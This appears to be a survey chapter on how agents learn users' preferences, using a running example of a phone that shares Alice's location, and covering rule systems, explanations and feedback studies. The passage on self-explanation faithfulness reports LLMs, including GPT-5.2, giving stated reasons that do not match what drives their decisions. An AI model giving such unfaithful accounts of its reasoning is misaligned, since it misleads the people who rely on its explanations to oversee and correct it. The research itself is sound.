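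The system follows the branches from the top and gives the decision of the last rule whose conditions hold. An exception can therefore affect only requests that would otherwise have received the decision of the rule above it. If a separate rule lets Alice's family see where she is at any time, the clinic exception does not apply to that rule, and her sister can still find her at the clinic. Alice would have to correct the family rule separately, probably after an unwanted disclosure.

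Paul Compton and R. Jansen set out the reasoning behind the method in 1990. According to *Ripple Down Rules*, a summary from the University of New South Wales, they argued that experts cannot explain how they reach a conclusion and can only justify it in a particular context, so the system should collect their knowledge one case at a time. Their argument agrees with Nisbett and Wilson's view of self-knowledge. The method also takes advantage of the fact that it is easier to see what distinguishes two cases than to describe a whole policy.

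A stated reason can still be wrong. Alice might choose "Dan" as the relevant difference because he annoyed her that morning, and the system would then hide her location from him at the office as well. Her two cases would not reveal the mistake. User-controllable policy learning could check the same edit against all her ratings of requests from Dan, but the check would be informative only if she had rated enough of them.

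Ripple-down rules have had far more practical use than the other methods in this section. UNSW describes a pathology laboratory where pathologists built more than 16,000 rules as a small extension of their normal work. This shows that experts will keep correcting a system for a long time when the corrections are quick and part of their job. With that many rules, though, nobody could realistically read the whole policy. Pathologists also have professional standards and colleagues who can check their comments, so their experience may not apply to people who correct a phone in their spare time.

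### Principles and rules in ordinary language

A language model can apply rules that no ordinary program could, such as "don't be pushy with busy professors". It can also draft such rules from people's comments, corrections and choices. This idea comes partly from Constitutional AI, which guides a model's behaviour with a list of written principles and so reduces the need for constant human feedback. ConstitutionMaker helps people turn their feedback into such a list. Inverse Constitutional AI starts from people's choices between pairs of outputs and searches for principles that would reproduce those choices.

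*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections to build policies for an agent that organizes university seminars. The organizer starts with a set of ready-made rules in plain English, including one to stop contacting people who have not replied to three emails. The agent highlights the rule it is following, proposes a plan and drafts the emails. The organizer can edit the drafts, and the agent reuses the edits. In the paper's example, an organizer named Lee corrects the format of a date in one invitation, and the next draft uses the corrected format.

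When a speaker asks to present by video and no rule covers the request, the agent stops and asks Lee what to do. He types "Zoom is allowed." The system answers the speaker, records the situation and adds a rule that lets speakers present by video if they ask, so it will not consult him when the next speaker makes the same request.

This saves Lee a question but turns an answer about one speaker into a rule for everybody. He might have agreed only because this speaker was a professor he was keen to invite. Alice's objection to Bob being refused could also have led to several different rules. The policies stay visible in a panel and Lee can edit them, but he can notice a problem only if he reads the new rule and thinks about who else it covers.

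Organizers can practise with simulated speakers before the agent sends any real email, and a simulated day takes only a minute or two. They therefore see unusual cases early, which should help with criteria drift. Long and colleagues had ten people use the system in a laboratory over two days. The participants grew more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the system more, but still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context. Their greater reliance doesn't show that the policies had become more accurate, since they may simply have got used to the system.

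### Asking only when accuracy drops

An agent that asks about every unusual case could soon annoy its user. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system designed to limit its questions. It starts with a short conversation about the user's preferences, and a language model turns the answers into a numbered list of rules. CLIPR then makes decisions in batches and may ask for more information only when a batch goes unusually badly.

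"Unusually" has a precise meaning. If *μ* is the average accuracy of the batches so far and *σ* their standard deviation, the system considers a question when

*μ* − (accuracy of the latest batch) > *ασ*

The researchers mostly set *α* to 1.5. Suppose the first four batches were 90%, 80%, 90% and 80% accurate, and the fifth is 60% accurate. The average of all five is 80% and the standard deviation is about 11 points, so the threshold is about 16 points. The fifth batch is 20 points below the average, which exceeds the threshold. If it had been 75% accurate, the average would be 83% and the threshold nine points, so the drop of eight points would be too small. Even after a large drop, the language model first assesses whether the rules are likely to be at fault.

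The test compares the system only with its own record, so it cannot detect rules that are consistently bad. If every batch is 60% accurate, accuracy never drops, and the only questions come at the beginning, when there is no record to compare with. The formula also includes the latest batch in the average and standard deviation it is compared with, so with *α* at 1.5, no drop at the second or third batch can be large enough to trigger a question.

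The system also needs a measure of each batch's accuracy. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that the user accepts or rejects every decision and, after a rejection, names the option she wanted. In the experiments on existing data sets, stored answers took the user's place. So although CLIPR spares people follow-up questions, in its present form it still requires them to rate every decision. If Alice rated only one decision in five, the accuracy of a small batch would be too uncertain for the test to be reliable.

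When the user answers a question, the language model may revise the rules. The system then applies the old and new rules to decisions it has already made, and keeps the new ones only if they are at least as accurate. This guards against misleading answers and against good answers that the model turns into bad rules. For example, a participant in the researchers' study said to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the model wrote a rule to avoid it after lunch. The two would lead to different decisions at 1:30 pm.

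The check compares total accuracy, so a revision can make a correct decision wrong as long as it fixes another. According to the researchers' description of the algorithm, the check also covers only decisions made under the current rules, so a revision could bring back a mistake the system had already corrected. Ripple-down rule systems are stricter on this point because they check every cornerstone case after each change.

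Hyk and Saisubramanian tested the check by having a language model play a user who gave misleading answers and contradicted its true preferences. Across three data sets, the system rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions, and the check improved accuracy by 6, 2 and 11 percentage points. The other eight revisions had not reduced accuracy on the decisions the system checked, but with small batches, a bad rule can pass because no past decision tests it.

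The main comparisons on these data sets also used simulated users, each with a fixed set of preferences. CLIPR was 83%, 48% and 67% accurate. GATE, a system that asks similar questions but keeps the whole conversation instead of writing rules, was 64%, 34% and 60% accurate. Turning answers into explicit rules seems to have helped, though 48% is a reminder that the rules can be readable and still lead to wrong decisions half the time. (With no information about the user, the models were 28% accurate on that data set.)

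In a study with 30 people and a set of kitchen tasks, CLIPR was 84% accurate on situations similar to those it had used to form its questions, compared with 70% for GATE. On less familiar situations, CLIPR was 87% accurate and GATE 85%, a difference too small to be significant. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, yet the rules produced wrong decisions about one time in seven, so approving a rule's wording is a poor substitute for checking the decisions it produces.

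CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same. If Alice decides on Monday that colleagues should no longer see her after 16:00, the correct new rule will conflict with several afternoon disclosures that she rated as correct the week before, and the check will reject it. The old ratings are also a problem for user-controllable policy learning, but there Alice can still edit the rule by hand.

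## Showing users which rule produced a decision

To edit a rule by hand, Alice has to know which rule produced the decision she objects to. A *rule explanation* is a message that names that rule. A useful explanation also lists the facts that made the rule apply, because the error may be in the facts. If the phone hid Alice's location because it mistook her office for the clinic next door, she should correct the map rather than the rule. PeopleFinder's audit screen named the rule behind each decision. Accuracy was better in its field pilots, but there were several possible causes besides the screen.

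### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose Alice's phone now has two rules, and a rule that hides her location always overrides one that shows it:

1. Show my location to colleagues on weekdays between 9:00 and 17:00.
2. Hide my location from everyone while I am at a clinic.

At 17:35 on Thursday, Alice is at a clinic. Carol, who has offered to drive her home, asks for her location, and the phone denies the request.

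| Alice's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the phone refuse? | Rule 2 applied, because Alice was at a clinic. |
| Why didn't it show Carol the location? | Rule 1 did not apply. Carol is a colleague and Thursday is a weekday, but 17:35 is after 17:00. |
| What if Alice deleted rule 2? | The phone would still refuse, because no rule would allow the request. |

A "why" explanation shows which rule fired, meaning the rule whose conditions held and that settled the decision. A "why not" explanation shows which failed condition prevented the decision Alice expected. A "what if" explanation shows what an edit would change. The phone can work this out by running the edited policy on the logged request, or on every request in the log. Alice might learn that without rule 2, her manager would have seen that she was at the clinic on Monday morning.

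If Alice read only the first answer, she would probably delete rule 2, but Carol still could not see her. If she read only the second, she would extend her hours to 18:00, which would not help either, because rule 2 overrides rule 1. Carol can see Alice only if Alice makes both edits or writes an exception for Carol that overrides rule 2. The exception is safer because it keeps the clinic hidden from everyone else.

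### When several rules apply, or none

One way to test whether a rule caused a decision is to remove it and see whether the decision changes. Removing rule 2 would not change the refusal of Carol's request, even though the rule fired, because no rule allows the request. In such cases the phone should show the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, which here is a single new exception for Carol. If Alice wants to change only her existing rules, she has to delete rule 2 and extend the hours in rule 1.

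When one applicable rule is enough to allow a disclosure, the explanation should list every rule that allowed it. For example, Alice might have one rule that shares her location with colleagues and another that shares it with her running club. Dan belongs to both groups, and both rules allow his request at 16:00. If the explanation names only the colleagues rule, Alice might remove Dan from "colleagues" to stop the sharing, but her phone would still show him her location because he is in the running club.

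When no rule applies, the system uses its default and has no rule to show. This happened when the phone refused Bob at 17:20 on Tuesday. The phone could list every rule that didn't apply, but a list of 20 rules would be too long to read. Ranking the rules by how many conditions failed does not help much. The rule for colleagues failed on one condition (the hour), but a rule for family would also fail on just one, since Bob isn't family. Alice could make the colleague rule apply by extending its hours by 20 minutes, but no similarly small change would make the family rule fit Bob. The size of the edit needed is therefore a better guide to which rule she would want to see.

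The log also has to record which version of the policy produced each decision. If Alice extends her hours on Wednesday and asks on Thursday about Tuesday's refusal, an explanation based on her current rules would be wrong.

### Seeing and editing a classifier's reasons

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared types of explanation in a 2009 experiment with more than 200 participants. They showed participants examples of a system's decisions with different explanations, then tested how well the participants understood the system. Those who got "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. Participants who got "why not" explanations understood less but still performed adequately. The researchers did not test whether participants could use what they had learned to correct the system.

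Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested exactly that. In explanatory debugging, a program shows the reasons for each prediction and the user corrects those reasons directly. The researchers' prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the sizes of the folders with the evidence from each word:

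odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (the product, over the words in the message, of each word's probability in hockey ÷ its probability in baseball)

In an invented example, the folders hold 60 hockey messages and 40 baseball messages. A new message contains "Canadian", which is twice as likely in hockey messages, and "pitcher", which is four times as likely in baseball messages. The odds of hockey are 60/40 × 2 × 1/4 = 0.75, or a probability of 43%, so the message goes into the baseball folder. EluciDebug displays all these factors, with folder sizes as bars and words drawn larger the more strongly they indicate one folder. The user can add words, remove them or drag a bar to make a word count for more.

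The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. It started with ten labelled messages, and participants could label up to 1,185 more. One group had the explanations and the word controls, while the other could only label messages. The table reports accuracy as F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Alice's phone, with a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%, would have an F1 of 0.53.

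| Average per participant | Labels only (37 people) | Explanations and word controls (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words EluciDebug was using | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The group with explanations also made about 61 changes to words, but each of its actions improved the classifier roughly twice as much as an action in the labels-only group. The third row comes from a later analysis in which Kulesza and colleagues let the classifiers use every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only group then did better because it had supplied almost four times as many labels, but it never did better when both groups had taken the same number of actions. People who can label a message in a few seconds may therefore do best by labelling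 many messages. Alice gets only five requests a day, so her situation is closer to the one in which editing reasons helped.

The 52% improvement overstates how much better the explanation group understood the classifier. During the test, participants in that group could see a list of the classifier's important words, much like the one in EluciDebug. Most of their advantage came from questions about words with no obvious connection to the topic, where such a list would help most. Few people in either group understood the role of folder size. The explanation group averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on questions about it and the other group 0.6, although EluciDebug had displayed the folder sizes with every prediction. Alice could similarly overlook that her phone refuses a request mainly because she has refused most requests in the past.

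### Do explanations only raise trust?

An explanation might make people trust a system more without improving its decisions. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which convincing explanations led people to rely on a system too much or made them worse at detecting its mistakes. The increase in trust that Lim, Dey and Avrahami measured is also compatible with this concern, although their participants understood the system better too.

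Kulesza and colleagues had given one group both explanations and word controls, so their experiment could not separate the effects of the two. Smith-Renner and colleagues varied them independently in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails a naive Bayes classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. A third of the participants could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third picked three words the classifier should use. The classifier was 76.5% accurate in the first experiment and 94.4% accurate in the second.

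With the weaker classifier, explanations reduced trust and made participants more frustrated and less willing to use the program. The chance to give feedback had the opposite effects, and explanations without any way to respond were the worst combination. Many participants in this first experiment could see that the program was relying on poor words, and lower trust is a reasonable response to a program that gets a quarter of its decisions wrong. With the stronger classifier, explanations had no clear overall effect on trust, though participants felt they understood it better.

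The evidence on accuracy is less favourable to explanations. After the first experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to the classifier. Labels raised its accuracy to 83.6% and suggested words raised it to 86.2%, but seeing an explanation made a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that the benefit in the EluciDebug experiment came mainly from the word controls. But they did not update the classifier during the session, so participants couldn't see the effect of their feedback and use the next explanation to find remaining errors, as EluciDebug's users could after every edit.

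### When the stated reason is not the cause

A program that applies written rules can show users the exact rule it applied. EluciDebug's explanations are similarly direct, because they show the actual factors its classifier multiplies. Kulesza and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if everything in it is true of the program and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. They chose naive Bayes for EluciDebug partly because it is simple enough to explain soundly and completely.

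A random forest with hundreds of trees is too complicated to show Alice, but a designer could build a short list of rules that imitates it and show her that instead. If the list matches the forest on 90% of requests, it will imply the opposite of what the phone did on one request in ten. Even when the list and the forest agree, they may base the decision on different factors.

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any decision, which makes the problem harder to notice. Researchers distinguish *faithful* explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, from *plausible* ones, which may merely sound reasonable (*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, 2026). Nisbett and Wilson made much the same distinction about people.

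Nobody can directly read a language model's reasons, so researchers change the input and check whether the output changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The researchers insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the insertion changes the model's judgement of Jordan, but should not cite it as a reason if the judgement stays the same.

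The largest recent test of "why" explanations is fairly encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each model would answer in a similar case, usually one with one or two facts changed. They did this with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

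gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer were less useful, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanation seems to contain information that an outsider lacks.

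However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Someone who read the first explanation would have expected it to continue straight again.

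The evidence on "why not" explanations is weaker. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates such as films, then name one they had ruled out and a fact missing from its profile. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile did contain the fact. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. This changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length for one set of three models, but the difference was not significant for a second set of three. In another run, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the rejected candidate's profile than when added to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. Some of the effect may therefore come from editing the profile, whatever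 the new sentence says.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests "what if" explanations by asking models to propose edits that would change their own decisions, then checking whether the edits worked. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the proprietary models they tested, so a larger model will not necessarily give more faithful explanations.

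Faithfulness is difficult to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and that asking for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the available tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results. A good result on one test therefore doesn't guarantee that Alice can believe the next explanation she reads.

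### Checking each instruction separately

A designer can avoid depending on the model's account of its own decision by splitting up the user's instructions. Alice might write three of them:

- Show my location to anyone I am about to meet.
- Hide my location when I am somewhere private.
- Hide my location from people who keep asking.

If one prompt contains all three instructions, the model returns a decision and perhaps a reason, which may not be what actually produced the decision. The system could instead ask the model separately whether each instruction applies to the request. An ordinary program then combines the three answers and refuses if any "hide" instruction applies. For Carol's request, the answers might be yes, yes and no, so the program would refuse and record that the second instruction caused the refusal.

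The explanation now shows the instruction that caused the refusal, as it would in a rule engine. It doesn't show why the model counted a clinic as private, but Alice can judge that herself and rewrite the instruction if she disagrees. EvalGen similarly has separate checks for each criterion. DoubleAgents highlights the rule it is following, but if a language model picks the rule to highlight, the highlight is only another self-report.

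Checking each instruction separately takes more computation and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. With 20 instructions, each request needs 20 answers. If each answer is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Not every error changes the decision, but one mistaken "yes" to a "hide" instruction is enough for a refusal, so a long list could make the phone too strict. Some instructions, such as "Be more relaxed with close friends", also make no sense on their own because they modify other instructions.

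Another method takes less computation because it keeps the single prompt and investigates only the decisions Alice questions. The system reruns the request with one instruction missing each time. Because the model's answers can vary, the system should run each version several times. If the model refuses ten times out of ten with the instruction about private places and once in ten without it, that instruction very probably caused the refusal. Like the removal test for rules, this method fails when two instructions would each lead to a refusal, because removing either one changes nothing.

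### Can users tell whether an update helped?

After Alice changes a rule or accepts a proposal, she still has to judge whether the new policy is better. People tend to assume that it is. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, 53% of the participants who had given no feedback still expected the classifier to correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat studied how to help people notice when an update has made an agent worse (*Assessing Policy Updates*, 2025). Their 280 participants trained an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants knew how many points everything was worth. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent on one board and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The system then picked whichever of its ready-made policies best matched their corrections.

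One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. Depending on the group, they watched the policies on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or a "salient-contrast" board, where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy scored better on average across 18 boards. In the group with automatic updates, 65% of the updates were improvements by this standard.

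When an update was harmful, participants who saw the contrast board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. This is probably because the system had picked the new policy for agreeing with their corrections on that board, so it was likely to look good there. Agents trained by the contrast-board group also scored higher, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group with automatic updates.

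Participants' satisfaction ratings did not reflect this difference. Those who saw the same board and those who saw the contrast board were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and the same-board group gave higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey could easily choose the version that leads people to accept harmful updates.

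For Alice, the equivalent of the same board is a replay of Bob's request at 17:20. Every proposal that lets Bob through would pass that test, including one that shows her location to everyone all day. She would learn more from requests that the old and new rules decide differently, such as one from Dan at 17:50. Solomon and colleagues could find the most informative board because they knew the value of every ball and lava tile. Alice's phone can find the decisions that would change, but it has no score for how much each one matters to her. It would have to show her several, perhaps starting with new disclosures of her location, because she cannot take those back.

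## How much feedback people will give beyond yes or no

When Alice marks the refusal of Bob's 17:20 request as wrong, she could add that he was waiting to meet her. Her phone could learn much more from this than from the rating alone. But she may not be able or willing to put her reasons into useful words, and she may have stopped bothering by her sixth week with the phone. Most of the research is about whether people can give such feedback, and its participants were recruited, and often paid, to do so in a single session.

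### The reasons people offer

*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with 13 students who had no background in computer science. They received printouts of emails from an employee of the energy company Enron, which two learning programs had sorted into four folders, such as "Personal" and "Resume". Each printout explained the choice of folder with a rule, a list of words or a similar email. For 45 minutes, the students corrected the folder choices and suggested anything they thought would improve the sorting. They had no difficulty giving plenty of feedback.

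The group's longer account, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, counts 331 suggestions, about 25 per student.

| Kind of suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | look for "changes" and "policy" in company news |
| Give a word more or less weight | 12% | "payroll" should count for more than "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | recognize web addresses |
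| Combine features | 5% | treat a first and last name as one item |
| Use relationships | 4% | file a reply with the message it answers |
| Other | 16% | allow "not" in rules |

The type of explanation students saw influenced their suggestions. Explanations that listed words produced 69% of the suggestions about weights, and those that showed a similar email produced 63% of the suggestions about combining features. If Alice's phone shows the hour as the reason for a refusal, she will probably comment on the hour.

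The setting also encouraged feedback. A facilitator handed over each email, and the researchers told the students they wanted help making an email assistant work as well as possible. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, made comments optional. They paid 36 online workers to teach a program to predict whether somebody earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve of them saw each prediction with a bar chart of the facts behind it and could comment on the chart.

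Those 12 people left 258 comments in 480 trials. About 45% of the comments were too vague to use, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement, so the researchers got a usable comment in about 30% of trials. In more than half of the usable comments (81 of 142), participants asked for a fact to count for more or less, and they typically mentioned only one fact. Just one participant suggested a fact that was missing from the chart. Alice's remark about the meeting would be this kind of comment if her phone didn't record meetings. Such comments are the most valuable, because a program can't learn from ratings alone to use information it doesn't have.

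### Which suggestions improved the program

Stumpf's group estimated that existing learning programs could use a little over half of the students' suggestions. Many of the others required knowledge that the programs lacked, such as the fact that Ken Lay ran Enron. The researchers then tried two ways of using the suggestions about words and weights, which made up 65% of the total. The programs learned from 50 sorted emails, plus 11 that the students had commented on, and then sorted 371 others into two folders.

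One method turned the suggestions into constraints on a naive Bayes classifier. The program ignored any word a student dismissed. If a student said a word was important, the program had to treat it as evidence for the student's chosen folder, and as stronger evidence than the ten best words the student had not picked. On average, this made the program less accurate than using only the students' corrected folders, by 5% with suggestions from the word-list explanations and about 3% with those from the similar-email explanations.

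Stumpf and colleagues found several reasons why students' suggestions did not always help the program. Students often named words it had already learned, such as "enron" for company news, which added nothing. Other students named too few words to change many decisions. Some suggestions, applied as constraints, also forced the program to distort weights that had fitted the emails well.

The other method used the student's words to sort more emails for training. For each folder, the program listed the words the student had called important. It counted how many of them appeared in each unsorted email, weighted the counts by the ordinary classifier's confidence, and provisionally filed the clearest cases. It then learned from those emails as if somebody had labelled them. With the word-list suggestions, this was more accurate than learning from corrected folders alone for 11 of the 13 students,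 and the overall improvement was statistically significant. With the similar-email suggestions, it was more accurate for 7 of 12, and the improvement was not significant.

The gains were largest for students whose corrections alone had produced a poor program, in some cases less than 50% accurate. But such a program is not hard to improve on, because 283 of the 371 test emails belonged in "Personal", and putting every email there would have been 76% accurate. The method also needs many unsorted cases, which somebody who gets five location requests a day will not have for months.

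Asking for reasons can even make the ordinary labels worse. In the income study, the program learned equally well whether workers saw only the facts, the facts and a prediction, or both with an explanation. But explanations made workers who had done poorly on the practice questions more likely to accept a wrong prediction, while those who had done well gave better labels. Alice knows more about her own wishes than those workers knew about strangers' incomes, but she may be as easy to sway on kinds of request she has not thought about before. The study does not show whether the comments would have improved the program, because Ghai and colleagues trained it only on the labels.

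Another obstacle used to be that programs could not understand ordinary sentences. In the pilot study for *Ruler* (Evensen, Ge and Demiralp, 2020), participants wrote their reasons in English and a program turned them into rules. They struggled to find sentences the program could parse, and the researchers dropped the tool from the main study. Their own system lets users mark the relevant words in a text and choose from a list of rules it generates. Somebody who marks "book" and "great" in a favourable review might see a rule that gives a favourable label to any item described with a positive adjective. Ten data scientists found this easier than writing rules as program code, and the resulting models were about as accurate. They could all program, so we can't infer much from their experience about how ordinary users would cope with a list of formal rules.

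Language models have largely solved the problem of parsing people's reasons, but a vague reason such as "He was waiting for me" still fits several different rules, and a language model will readily write any of them.

### Do people want to give reasons?

*Power to the People* (2014) reviews research on people who train learning programs. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues warn designers against treating users as oracles, the active learning term for a source that answers any number of questions correctly. In one study they reviewed, people teaching a robot found its constant questions annoying. They also argue that people naturally want to give more than labels, for example by suggesting features. These two findings are compatible, since someone can enjoy explaining what she wants and still dislike answering questions that a program selects to improve its learning.

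Stumpf and colleagues describe giving feedback as an investment of attention, in which the user weighs the improvement she expects against the time feedback takes and the risk that the program will misuse it. The risk is real, since their own first method reduced accuracy. People also differ in how much they enjoy the work. In the income study, explanations lowered satisfaction only among workers who said they did not much like thinking through complex problems.

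Giving corrections may also make people think less of a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 paid online workers 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. All the workers said whether the boxes were right. One group also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and the researchers told them the program would learn from these corrections. The researchers had actually prepared every box in advance, with mistakes in 18 photographs.

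The workers who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it was less accurate. This happened whether the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the session, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. The researchers suggest that correcting a mistake takes effort, which makes the mistake more memorable. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust.

The effect looks less certain in a later paper by the same researchers, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). It combined part of the earlier data with new participants, for a total of 107. According to the abstract, feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was significant in this experiment, though the one on perceived accuracy came close. The only significant difference was that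 people who corrected boxes thought the program had changed more for the worse.

The paper also reports two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, on a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could change the program's list of the five most relevant words, but this had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people don't mind giving feedback on matters of opinion, because they are shaping the program to match their own judgment, whereas redrawing a box only fixes an obvious mistake. That would help Alice, whose location policy is a matter of opinion. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the original effect may have been smaller than it first appeared.

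Participants in all groups of both text experiments came to believe that the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Users' reports that a system has improved since they began giving it feedback are therefore poor evidence that the feedback worked.

### What people do when nobody pays them

None of these experiments lasted longer than one session, and most participants had to give feedback to finish a paid task. Ordinary users never have to press a feedback button. Companies seldom publish how often people do, but small differences in effort seem to greatly affect the number. When Netflix tested thumbs up or thumbs down in place of its five-star scale, it collected about three times as many ratings, and it dropped the stars in 2017.

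A low rate of feedback can make learning impractically slow. Suppose Alice rates 2% of her phone's decisions. At five requests a day, that is one rating every ten days. The 140 ratings that were enough to learn a single rule in the earlier calculation would take her almost four years.

People also have less reason to press a button that seems to do nothing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended videos. The button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing for the control group. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

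| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The most effective control is also the one closest to a written rule, because it names what to exclude. "Not interested" leaves YouTube to guess whether the user dislikes the topic or the presenter, or has already seen the video. The same ambiguity affects Mozilla's measurement, which counted similar videos as unwanted, although a person who rejects one cooking video may be happy to see others. YouTube responded that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. The volunteers were unpaid, so they were more like ordinary users than the online workers were, but people who install an extension to reject recommendations are probably unhappier with YouTube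 than most.

Several platforms have since begun to accept written requests. In late 2025, YouTube tested a home page that users could adjust by typing what they wanted to see, and Instagram introduced a screen where users can see the topics it associates with them and add or remove some. On Threads, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of, which affects their feed for three days.

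The expiry date limits the damage if the system misunderstands a request or the user changes her mind, but she has to repeat the request if she wants the change to last. These controls let the user give richer feedback when she chooses, which avoids the annoyance of constant questions. Measuring how much the controls change what people see would take an experiment like Mozilla's, with a control group whose requests had no effect.

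### Approval by habit

An AI agent that asks permission before each action always gets a response, because it can't continue without one. This solves the problem of ignored buttons, but users may approve actions they don't want. In an engineering post on its coding agent's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. It reported 97% in the August 2026 post mentioned earlier. Neither figure shows how many of the actions users wanted.

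Suppose Alice approves every prompt she doesn't read and decides correctly on every one she does. Two very different situations would then produce the same approval rate.

| Per 100 prompts | Alice reads all of them | Alice reads 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Actions she does not want | 3 | 10 |
| Prompts she refuses | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts she approves | 97 | 97 |
| Unwanted actions she approves | 0 | 7 |

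In the right-hand column, the agent learns almost nothing from an approval. The chance that Alice wants the action is 90% before she responds and 90/97, or about 93%, after she approves. A refusal is much stronger evidence, because she refuses only prompts she has read. A program that gave approvals and refusals the same weight would treat all seven of the unwanted actions she approved as wanted. These errors all push the agent toward doing more without asking, so they don't cancel out as random errors tend to.

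Even a deliberate approval may not express a general preference. Alice may let the agent delete a folder because she is in a hurry and has a backup, but she would not want it to delete folders in general.

Users may respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let its coding agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that some people stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. Like a refusal, an interruption takes effort, so it is better evidence of what the user wants than a routine click. But the two groups may have differed from the start, so these figures do not prove that individuals change their habits as they gain experience.

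A designer can check whether users read what they approve. If Alice approves a 200-word command in half a second, she has not read it, and the agent should not learn from her answer. The agent could also show her 50 randomly chosen approvals at the end of the week and ask whether she still agrees with them. If she had read only 30% of the prompts but read this list more carefully, she would find three or four approvals she regretted.

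### What a reason must save

The times below are rough estimates of how long different kinds of feedback took in the experiments. Each is the session length divided by the number of items or actions.

| What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|
| Judged a photograph, in some groups also correcting boxes (Honeycutt and colleagues) | 9 seconds |
| Labelled an email (Kulesza and colleagues) | 10 seconds |
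| Labelled an email or adjusted a word (Kulesza and colleagues) | 17 seconds |
| Judged a textbook passage, in some groups also choosing relevant words (Honeycutt and colleagues) | 25–32 seconds |
| Sorted emails and suggested improvements, per suggestion (Stumpf and colleagues) | 106 seconds |

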